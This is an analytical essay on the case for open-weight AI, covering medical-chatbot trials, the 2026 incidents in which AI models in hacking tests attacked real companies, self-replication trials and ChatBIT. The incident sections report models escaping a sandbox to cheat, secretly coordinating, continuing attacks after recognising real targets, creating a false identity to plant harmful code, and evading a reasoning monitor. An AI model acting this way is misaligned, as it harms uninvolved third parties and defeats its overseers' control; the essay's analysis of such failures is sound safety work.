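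Inspecting Llama 3's weights would not have revealed that people leave out symptoms or ignore good suggestions, and exam questions didn't reveal it either. The researchers gave the models 236 questions on the same medical conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while people using it scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late (2026)* attributes this gap to benchmarks starting after somebody has turned the patient's complaint into a tidy case, which leaves the first contact between patient and model untested.

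The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did. They did well in different scenarios from those in which real people did well.

Llama 3 chose the right course of action less than half the time when tested without participants, even given the whole scenario. Anyone with the weights and a few good test cases could have found this weakness.

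Bean and colleagues are outsiders, so outside scrutiny did find the problem, as Zuckerberg's defenders could fairly point out. But they found it in GPT-4o too, without its weights, and they used all three models over the internet. They needed a large number of ordinary people, and paying them £2.25 each cost roughly £2,900, not counting the doctors' and researchers' time. Many universities could afford that for an open or a closed model.

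### Health advice from newer models

The models in the trial are now old, so its results should not be assumed to apply to current chatbots. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but did not know whether real users would benefit.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In February, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published a safety evaluation of it. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls this the first independent one. The researchers collected 960 responses to written cases and compared them with doctors' judgements. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of true emergencies and too urgent in 65 percent of non-urgent cases.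 It did well on the cases in between.

Some of that failure may come from the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure (2026)* describes a partial repeat with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other models, using both exam-style questions and messages written as a patient might write them. The format affected how often the models seemed to fail. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots (2026)* found that the chatbots were good at recognising emergencies, though they tended to recommend more urgent care than necessary. However, another language model wrote the patients' messages, and the Oxford-led trial gives reason to doubt that results with simulated patients predict how real ones will fare.

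Chatbots can also give poor answers to simpler questions. Houston (2026) reports in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* that a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in one test were "highly problematic".

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of people with real symptoms, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four gathered more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and their accuracy was on average 27.57 percent higher. The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, although the doctors couldn't ask questions of their own. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a clinician, so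 the accuracy figures are based on a small share of the users. The study also doesn't show whether people then went to the right place for care.

Still, this is good evidence that better interviewing can repair part of the failure that Bean and colleagues found. The five versions used the same model with different instructions. Anyone who builds a health app on Llama can add similar instructions, but Meta can't add them to apps that other people run.

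### Repeating a trial on the same model

Open weights have an advantage for this kind of research because a downloaded model stays the same. Zuckerberg mentions that businesses don't want a closed provider to change or withdraw a model they rely on, and researchers have the same problem. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions (2026)*, a psychiatry study, compared answers that ChatGPT and another service gave in mid-2025. Both had been updated by the time the study came out and might now answer differently. The team that partly repeated the ChatGPT Health test couldn't include ChatGPT Health because OpenAI didn't offer it in their region.

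By contrast, a university could download Llama 3 in 2030 and repeat the Oxford-led trial on the same model. That would help establish whether the original result was sound. It would do less to protect patients, who by then would be using other models or medical versions of Llama with different training and instructions.

Publishing the conversations also helps, and doesn't require open weights. Bean and colleagues released all 1,800 of theirs, including those with GPT-4o. *How sensitive do we want AI to be? (2026)* reused some of them to judge how well the models communicate as doctors. When one model failed to respond, one rater took it for a technical fault and the other for hostility, which suggests people reading the same conversation can disagree about what went wrong.

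### Influence on billions of users

The letter's other ordinary example of unintentional harm is the influence AI will have on the billions of people who use it. Farrugia-Roberts replies that such harms can be small in any one conversation but serious once they add up. A model's answers vary with chance and context, so a slight tendency may go unnoticed for a long time, no matter how many people use the model. Even after someone notices it, the cause is hard to trace, for the reasons he gives about training data and later changes.

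*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) shows how this could happen in a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35 percent to 47.6 percent. A patient whose answer changed because of the advertisement would have no way of knowing, especially if the drug was a reasonable choice.

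The researchers could measure this because they suspected advertisements and could compare answers with and without them. Open weights make such experiments easier. But finding an influence that nobody suspects would probably require searching months or years of records of real use, and the companies that run the services hold most of those records. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, for example, draws on 116,890 sessions from one symptom-checking website's logs, which cover users' symptoms, the advice they got and whether they meant to seek care.

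Meta has records of this kind for its own AI service. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company's policies let it train its AI systems on nearly every interaction people have with the service. Meta has no such records for the copies of Llama that others run. A contributor to The Hill criticised Meta for this, but the letter presents it as a benefit because organisations can adapt Llama without Meta or anyone else seeing their data. This does benefit a hospital with confidential patient records, but it also means that evidence of a slow, widespread harm would be scattered among thousands of operators, many of whom may keep no records.

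OpenAI could search ChatGPT's conversations for such a harm, though the public would have to trust it to do so and to publish what it found. No single company has enough of Llama's conversations to do such a search.

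## A Meta model breaks into another company's systems

An AI agent can do harm directly, whereas the chatbots in the Oxford-led trial could harm patients only through what the patients did with the answers. On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test of its hacking ability. Neither Meta nor the contractor running the test wanted this, so the harm was unintentional by Zuckerberg's definition, like bad health advice. Critics of the letter had objected two years earlier that this category is too broad, because what works against ordinary mistakes may not work against an AI system pursuing goals that nobody gave it.

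### What Meta disclosed

AI developers measure a model's hacking ability with an exercise called capture the flag. The model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a piece of hidden information, the flag. Testers normally run the exercise in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, so that the model can attack only the practice machines.

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports Meta's explanation that Irregular, an outside company that runs such tests for Meta, had misconfigured the environment and left the model with internet access, and that the model then exploited a security flaw in a third party's service. The Information, citing people familiar with the matter, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the other company's internal systems. According to the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1*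 entry, Meta had not publicly confirmed either point.

Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and that the model had neither escaped a sandbox nor done anything sophisticated. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, reported for NPR that Irregular also said the opening to the internet was easy to find. Irregular has an interest in making the model's role sound unremarkable, but its account agrees with what Meta has described of the event.

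Meta did not name the company or say in its statement when the break-in happened, how long it lasted, how much damage the model did, or whether the model had worked out that its target was real. According to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a spokesperson promised "a full retrospective" once Meta had the facts. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was surprised by how long the AI companies had taken to notice such behaviour, and that they had not been watching the tests as they ran.

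Two days after the disclosure, Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Zuckerberg asking for answers by 7 September. She wanted the model's full instructions, a timeline and an explanation of which safeguards Meta had reduced for the test. She wrote that the model had "gained unauthorized internet access" and left an environment meant to be isolated. This goes beyond Meta's account, in which the connection was already open. If Meta is right, the model did not have to break through a restriction to get online, and may not have known that anyone meant to close the connection.

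Blunt Rochester also asked what the model had been trying to achieve and how Meta had determined this, for instance by running it again from earlier points in the test. Anthropic reran its own models this way, and the results changed its view of what had gone wrong.

### The other breaches of that summer

OpenAI's case, disclosed on 21 July, was in one respect the most alarming of the group, because nobody had left a connection open. Two of its models were trying to cheat on a hacking test. According to Huo, they found a previously unknown flaw in their sandbox, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which held the answers. Osmonbekov adds that, without OpenAI's knowledge, the models had been using an internal message board to help each other with tasks.

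The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported break-ins at three organisations, all during tests set up with Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. It had not told them which systems were off limits. Each incident involved a different model, and the models behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

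- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. Early on, the model had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the internet it had reached was fake.
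- An unreleased research model broke into a company unconnected with the exercise. When it concluded that the company was real, it stopped.

At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to give the models the right goals. In September, it withdrew that judgement and added a fourth incident, which its earlier search had missed. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original test, editing the evidence about whether the internet was real. When they made it clearer that it was, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but usually attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had originally shown restraint, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

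Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It regretted relying on what they wrote about their own beliefs. But it found no sign that any of them had a goal beyond the exercise or had tried to hide what they did.

Google's incidents were the last to become public. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks such cases, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test by Irregular. Google said that the model stopped each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Google had known about the incidents since July but had decided that they did not need to be disclosed because they had not harmed the companies. Irregular's environment had also let an OpenAI model attack a real website that had the same name as an invented target.

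Britain's AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access on purpose, and in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges it found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action online. Willison quotes its account of the worst one, in which an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get a stranger's software project to accept harmful code and created a second false identity to vouch for it. The agent's attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real harm.

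The Meta model's breach resembles those by Anthropic's and Google's models far more than the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, because the Meta model did not have to break out. Gemini stopped when it recognised a real company, but Opus 4.7 continued. Nothing in Meta's statement indicates which of the two Muse Spark 1.1 resembled.

### Four ways to classify the breach

The people running Muse Spark 1.1 intended an attack only on a practice machine. They did not intend harm, so the event is unintentional harm in the letter's sense. Other classifications use different criteria.

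Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe wrote in a 2019 Lawfare article that people usually sort AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers did not want, and misuse, in which someone uses it to do wrong. They thought this focused too much on the last step before the harm, so they added structure, meaning the pressures and incentives that made the harm likely. One of their examples was what looked like a plain accident, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had detected the pedestrian, but Uber's developers had switched off its emergency braking under pressure to show a smoother ride.

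The Meta breach is an accident under their scheme. It also has a structural element, because several competing developers relied on one contractor, whose faulty setup exposed real companies to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Huo points out that Meta previewed a new coding agent on the day it disclosed the breach, but nothing Meta or Irregular has published shows that commercial haste caused the error.

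The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database first published in August 2024, collects risks from many earlier classifications. It records whether a human or an AI caused each risk and whether the cause was intentional, which it defines as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The repository was built for risks described in documents, but the same categories can be applied to events. Irregular's configuration error was human and unintentional. Opus 4.7's break-in was probably AI and intentional, since the model expected to enter a real company's systems and went ahead. It is not known whether Muse Spark 1.1's break-in was intentional.

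The International AI Safety Report 2026 divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The Meta breach was a malfunction, but it was not a loss of control, because nothing suggests that Meta was unable to stop the model once the company knew about the breach.

| Classification | What it asks | The Meta breach |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg's letter | Did those running the system intend harm? | Unintentional |
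| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Was it an accident, misuse or the product of wider pressures? | Accident, with reliance on one contractor as a structural factor |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Did a human or an AI cause it, and was it intended? | AI; intent unknown |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Was it malicious use, a malfunction or a systemic risk? | Malfunction, short of loss of control |

None of the four treats the breach as misuse, so Zuckerberg's classification is not unusual. But only the MIT scheme considers the AI's intent, which affects what Meta has to fix. If Muse Spark 1.1 had no reason to think its target was real, a properly sealed sandbox and clearer instructions would solve most of the problem. If it knew the target was real and continued, Meta also has to change the model.

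Meta has since adopted a finer division than the one in the letter. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* assesses loss of control as a separate domain, alongside cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

### A remedy meant for bugs

Zuckerberg's letter includes AI systems that act on aims of their own in its category of unintentional harm, so people overstate the objection when they say he left them out. But his remedy, examination by outsiders, is a way of dealing with bugs rather than with a system's own aims.

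Misaligned autonomous behaviour can be harder to find than a software bug, which stays in place while people look for it. The behaviour may appear only in a situation nobody thought to test, and a capable model may give a misleading account of it. Anthropic's investigation provides some of the best evidence of this. Its testing before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, and had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. When Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 records through an automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, the monitor missed the incident because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

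Anthropic also had access to the weights, the training data and 481 million transcripts, but it could not identify a single root cause for the biased reasoning. An outside group working from the weights of an open model would have less evidence.

Scrutiny is still useful. Anyone with the weights and the transcript could perform the reruns that overturned Anthropic's first judgement. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis, and it signed an agreement for the independent evaluator METR to investigate all four incidents. Newer models have also improved. In a simulated version of a faulty exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Part of the improvement may not be real, though, because the newer models took harmful actions only after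 stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, made a different complaint within days of the letter. He thinks Zuckerberg assumes that any harm must come from either a bad actor or a mistake, when it can also come from everyone following their own incentives. Competing companies may feel constant pressure to give their AI agents more authority and take people out of decisions. Each company's choice could be sensible given what its rivals are doing, and the outcome could still be one none of them wanted.

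Such harm would be unintentional under the letter's wording, because nobody running the systems meant to cause it. The definition can therefore cover Mowshowitz's case, but scrutiny does little to address it, because outsiders could examine every model involved and find that each one worked as its developer intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's third category covers harms of this sort.

Mowshowitz also explains why Linux is a poor guide here. A flaw in someone's copy of Linux mostly hurts that person, who has a strong reason to fix it. The company that Meta's model broke into had no part in the test and could not have checked the sandbox even if it had known about it. If an unsafe model harms strangers rather than the people running it, those people have less reason to look for faults or install fixes.

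Mowshowitz is wrong, however, to write that Zuckerberg never mentions existential or catastrophic risk, even to deny it. Zuckerberg refers to "truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios for humanity" and claims that openness helps with them, but he doesn't explain how. The phrase "science fiction" suggests that he isn't very worried about them.

### More holders, more chances to lose control

Matthew Farrugia-Roberts addresses that gap. In many of the catastrophic scenarios, a model unexpectedly acquires a dangerous ability during training, the developer's tests don't detect it, and people lose control suddenly, when, he writes, it is too late to file a bug report.

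He adds that wider access makes such an event more likely, adapting the programmers' saying about bugs: "given enough fingers, all catastrophes are shallow." Somebody has to push a model's capabilities recklessly, and the more developers and organisations hold the weights, the more likely it is that one of them will.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose each of *n* holders has the same small chance *p* of losing control of a model in a year, and that their failures are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is

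1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is one in a thousand, the combined risk is about half a percent for five companies and about 63 percent for a thousand holders. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows *p*.

The formula probably exaggerates the danger from copying a single model. All the holders start from the same weights, so their failures would not be independent. If the model has no tendency to misbehave, a thousand copies of it may be about as safe as five. Most holders also lack the hardware to make a large model much more capable. Tse and colleagues' decision to leave loss of control out of their framework for open-weight models is therefore defensible for now.

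But if the shared model has a dangerous tendency, many holders may run into it at around the same time, and nobody can recall the copies. Farrugia-Roberts's argument also becomes stronger as the hardware needed to improve a model gets cheaper. The argument does not depend on any of the holders being malicious, so the balance-of-power argument does not rebut it.

### Users who knowingly take a risk

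Some harms fall between intentional and accidental. For example, a small firm might build a customer service agent on Llama, give it access to clients' accounts, and leave out Llama Guard because the filter blocks too many harmless requests. Its engineers know that someone could trick the agent into moving money, but they are short of time and deploy it anyway, hoping no one will. If a client then loses money, the firm didn't intend the loss but knew it could happen.

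The criminal law term for this is recklessness, which the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code defines as the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and places between acting with knowledge of the result and negligence. Zuckerberg's definitions have no such middle category. Under them, the loss would be unintentional because the firm did not have "the goal of causing harm".

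That puts the case in the category where the remedy is scrutiny, which would help little because the firm already knows about the fault. Making the firm pay for the damage would help more. So would having a supplier that could insist on the filter, which is possible if the supplier hosts a closed model but not if it has published the weights. Mowshowitz considers broadening "intentional harm" to include deliberate risk-taking, but remarks that every company and government would then be guilty of some intentional harm.

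The British institute's test is a milder real example. The institute wanted to measure what the agents could do, so it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Willison was not at all surprised that they then attacked real targets. Nobody at the institute wanted that, but the risk was easier to foresee in this test than in Irregular's, where the testers believed the internet connection was closed.

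### The self-replication trials with Llama

In his letter, Zuckerberg treated self-replication as futuristic. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller model that Meta had released alongside the 405B model, could make a working copy of itself.

The researchers had tested two open-weight models, each connected to software that let it run commands on a computer. Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate running copy of itself in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in nine of ten. They concluded that AI systems had already crossed a red line and called for international cooperation to control self-replication.

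The researchers had instructed the models to replicate, so the trials measured ability rather than inclination. The models did what their users wanted, which is not misaligned autonomous behaviour. They already had access to the weights, and no security measures blocked them. Copying files and starting a program are routine computer tasks that a short script written by a person could have done. Ten trials per model are also too few to show much about how reliable the ability was.

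In a March 2025 follow-up, the Fudan group reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. A month later, Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of the abilities a model would need to spread across the internet, such as obtaining weights, money and computing power. The best model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on most groups of tasks when allowed several attempts. The models struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running, and the institute did not consider any of them a credible threat at the time.

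By December 2025, the institute had reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent. It had not seen a model try to replicate spontaneously, and thought an attempt would probably fail in real conditions. In the summer of 2026, models carried out long and resourceful operations against real companies, but Anthropic said none of the three it first described had tried to copy itself out. Blunt Rochester asked Meta whether it tests for this and what its tests had shown.

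Openness directly affects how easily a model could self-replicate. A closed model would first have to get its weights off its developer's servers, which the developer can guard. An open-weight model could skip this step, one of the harder ones, by downloading its own publicly available weights, though it would still need computers to run on.

### Closed models and Hugging Face's response

A defender of Zuckerberg could reply to much of this that the models in the 2026 breaches were closed. *Life After Llama* describes how Muse Spark marked Meta's turn away from publishing weights, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not published the weights of the models in their cases either. But keeping the weights private didn't stop any of these models from attacking third parties.

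This is a good reply to anyone who thinks closed models are inherently safe. It is weaker as a comparison with open-weight models, because nobody knows how often they do the same thing. The breaches came to light largely because big companies had kept records and searched them, and Anthropic's first search still missed one. Nobody is responsible for keeping and searching such records for downloaded models. According to Reuters, the US government told developers that its planned voluntary testing scheme for advanced models would not cover open-weight ones. CAISI has tested several anyway, but it can choose not to.

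Keeping their models closed did not prevent the harm, but it also left the developers able to prevent a repetition. Huo reported that OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted and restricted" the research model involved in its breach, which it could not have done if it had published the weights. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. A person who downloads an open model can run it without any such filter, much as the testers did.

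Openness did help the victim of OpenAI's breach. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This required submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. With the help of AI, the staff did in hours what would usually take days, and none of the attacker's data or the passwords in it left the company.

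In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded from this that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI. His company's business is hosting open models, so he could be expected to say this. The example still supports his point, because the closed models' safeguards hindered the person they should have helped. A closed provider could exempt defenders it has checked in advance, but companies would then depend on its approval.

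Hugging Face, however, was helped by having a capable model of its own to use. Its staff could not have inspected the weights of the models that attacked it. The episode therefore supports Zuckerberg's case for wide access to AI for defence more than his claim that scrutiny prevents unintentional harm. Attackers can use models without safeguards too.

The breaches also give some reason to doubt Zuckerberg's claim that unintentional harm accounts for most of people's concerns. Huo reported that researchers worried less about agents going rogue than about scammers and states having serious hacking ability. If they are right, intentional harm is the greater danger, and Zuckerberg claims much less of an advantage for open models there.

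Five days after the disclosure, Zuckerberg published an essay warning against the concentration of advanced AI in a few hands. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote two responses. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed that shared access to open AI is important protection when AI can hack voting and benefits systems. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, cited the hacking incidents and asked how Meta or anyone else could expect to control something far more capable than people. He wants governments to pause the development of advanced AI, which would affect closed models as well as open ones.

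## Chinese military research built on Llama

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had turned one of Meta's Llama models into a military tool called ChatBIT. Zuckerberg had argued three months earlier that closing American models would not keep them from China, because Chinese spies would steal them. Meta had published the weights of the model used for ChatBIT, so the researchers did not have to steal them. ChatBIT probably had little military value, but the case shows how little a company can do when it objects to how someone uses its published weights.

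### What the researchers built

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights to gather and process intelligence and give reliable information for operational decisions. They planned to try it later on strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

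According to the paper, ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers did not explain how they measured this or say whether the tool had entered service. They used only 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called that "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens in most models' training data, and doubted that the researchers had achieved much.

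Pineau had a reason to play the story down, and her comparison is a little unfair, because ChatBIT kept whatever Llama had already learned. But the paper's own comparison is vague and was made by the people who built ChatBIT, so it is poor evidence that the tool worked well.

Pomfret and Pang also found a paper in which two researchers at a Chinese state aviation company with ties to the PLA used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air. Another paper described using Llama to process data for the police. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, said ChatBIT was the first substantial evidence that PLA experts were systematically trying to use open models, especially Meta's.

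It is not quite clear which Llama model the ChatBIT team used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 13B but say Meta released it in February 2023, when the first Llama came out. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it Llama-13B. Either model predates the letter by a year or more and has about a thirtieth as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B. ChatBIT is therefore a test of the policy Zuckerberg was defending, but it was not a result of the July 2024 release.

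If the model was the first Llama, the case also partly involves a leak. Meta had offered that model only to researchers who applied for it, but somebody soon posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Mowshowitz thinks Meta should have expected this, given how it released the model.

### Meta's ban and its exception for the United States

Meta's terms prohibit using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", weapons development, and other activities covered by US defence export controls. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke the company's policy. Meta also said it took measures to prevent misuse, but Pomfret and Pang point out that it has few ways to enforce its terms on a public model. RSIS (2025), an international studies school in Singapore, made the same point about Llama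 3.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta gave American defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) contrasted this with Meta's acceptable use policy. Meta's announcement, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), named fourteen partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was fine-tuning it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

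Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, did not mention ChatBIT. Meta had probably been arranging the partnerships for more than three days, so the announcement may not have been a response to the story.

Until November 2024, the ban probably restricted the American military more than the Chinese one. An American defence contractor has lawyers and could lose a great deal by breaching a licence, so it needed Meta's permission. The PLA's researchers used Llama without it. This fits Zuckerberg's view that restrictions mostly hurt the United States and its allies. But he was talking about keeping weights private, which does not rely on a licence to stop people from downloading a model.

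### Stealing weights and publishing them

ChatBIT can't show whether China would have stolen closed models. The researchers built ChatBIT on a Llama model much smaller than GPT-4, whose weights are private, and compared the two. This suggests that they didn't have GPT-4's weights, but the evidence is weak because army researchers with stolen weights would be very unlikely to describe them in a published paper.

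William Hannas, lead analyst at CSET, told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China out of the "cookie jar". Unlike Zuckerberg, he based this on how closely the best Chinese and American AI scientists work together. A 2023 CSET paper counted 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published work related to general AI. If Hannas is right, China would build strong models even without American weights.

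Many people share Zuckerberg's low opinion of the industry's security. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, set out five levels of security for model weights, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. In her 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that the industry was not on track to make the highest level available and that leading AI companies were not protected against states that made them a priority. She mentioned a Chinese engineer at Google who had left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

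Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, thought that releasing Llama 3.1 405B was beneficial but rejected Zuckerberg's argument about theft. He pointed out that a thief keeps stolen technology secret in order to exploit it, whereas publication gives it to everyone. The prospect of Chinese espionage is therefore no reason to give the same weights to criminals and terrorists, who could not have stolen them. Heim also thought that companies could improve security enough to make theft harder, even if they could not rule it out.

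This objection is strong, and Zuckerberg's account supports it. His complaint that closed models would reach America's adversaries but not universities or small businesses makes sense only if adversaries who steal the weights don't share them. So he also assumes that theft would spread a model far less widely than publication would.

Mowshowitz agrees that security at the leading companies is woefully inadequate but concludes that they should improve it. He calls Zuckerberg's position defeatist. He adds that if nobody could keep a model secret, the sensible response would be to prevent dangerous models from being built, since every one would end up in the wrong hands. He quotes Arthur Breitman, who gives nuclear submarine propellers as an example of military technology that China has not managed to steal or copy.

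The propeller comparison is imperfect because a navy can keep a propeller design in a few guarded buildings, whereas a company serving millions of customers has to hold its weights on many connected machines. Mowshowitz acknowledges that it is uncertain whether a company can protect a model while using it widely, and what that would cost. By December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of the kind Zuckerberg predicted.

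Since then, it has become clearer that a rival can copy much of a closed model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models. But in June 2026, Anthropic told a US Senate committee that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had sent about 28.8 million queries to its Claude models through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts (Hoefer, 2026, *28.8 Million Queries*). Three US security agencies then warned that Chinese AI companies were distilling leading American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) covers an allegation that some of this work serves military AI.

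These are accusations by a competitor and a rival government, but if they are true, Zuckerberg was partly right, because closing a model does not keep all of its abilities from China. Distillation is still worse for the copier than a download. It takes millions of queries and a new round of training and produces only an approximation, and the developer can close the accounts once it notices them.

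### The forecast that openness would keep America ahead

Zuckerberg also predicted that the United States would stay ahead by developing AI openly. Farrugia-Roberts asked why open models would benefit developers in democracies and not those working for hostile states, who can download the same files. Mowshowitz similarly objected that nobody maintains Linux to give America a lead in operating systems.

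Clegg made a better version of the argument in his announcement. He expected the world to settle on an open standard for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, whether or not the United States took part. If so, America would gain from the standard being American, because companies, banks and factories everywhere would build on it. This argument depends on people choosing American open models, and it can hold even if Chinese developers use Llama too.

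By 2026, people were increasingly choosing Chinese open models. Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face CEO* in August that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face. The site's autumn review found that the majority of its most popular open models were Chinese, according to the Chinese news report *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Developers had built more than 170,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. In one test of web page design, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, listed at $4.40 per million output tokens, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, listed at $50.

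American closed models still lead, but by a small margin. On an index of capability that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The Hugging Face review gives a range of two to five months. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's frontier-model strategy could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

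In 2024, Zuckerberg argued that openness would preserve an American lead. In his August 2026 essay, he wrote that the goal should be for American open models to become the best in the world, which implies that they had fallen behind, and that the government should remove the hurdles in their way. He also argued against restricting access to foreign open models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*.

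His defenders can say that the forecast was never properly tested, because most leading American companies kept their best models closed. China's progress also shows that open developers can stay close to the frontier, as he predicted. However, if Chinese companies rely on distilling American models, some of that progress depends on closed development. And he has so far been wrong to worry that closed development would make America lose its lead altogether.

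Open release may simply suit developers with less computing power. Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it had run short of capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines, so it could spread much further than Moonshot's hardware allowed. A company with plenty of chips has less to gain from publishing its weights.

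Because China leads in open models, a PLA researcher starting a project like ChatBIT today would have little reason to choose Llama.

### What a developer can do after finding a fault

Meta condemned the PLA's use of Llama but could not stop it. If Meta discovered that one of its published models was dangerous, it could not stop people from using that model either. Critics of open release often regard this as their strongest objection, because it does not depend on how likely any particular danger is.

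A company that hosts its own model has several options when something goes wrong. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists updating the filters, monitoring use, revoking access and shutting the model down. Publication weakens or removes each of them:

| Response to a fault | If the developer hosts the model | If the developer has published the weights |
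|---|---|---|
| Patch the model | Every user gets the new version at once | Users choose whether to install it |
| Restrict what it will do | New filters apply to every user | Users can leave the filters out |
| Suspend a user | The developer closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Withdraw the model | The developer switches it off | The developer can delete only its own copy |

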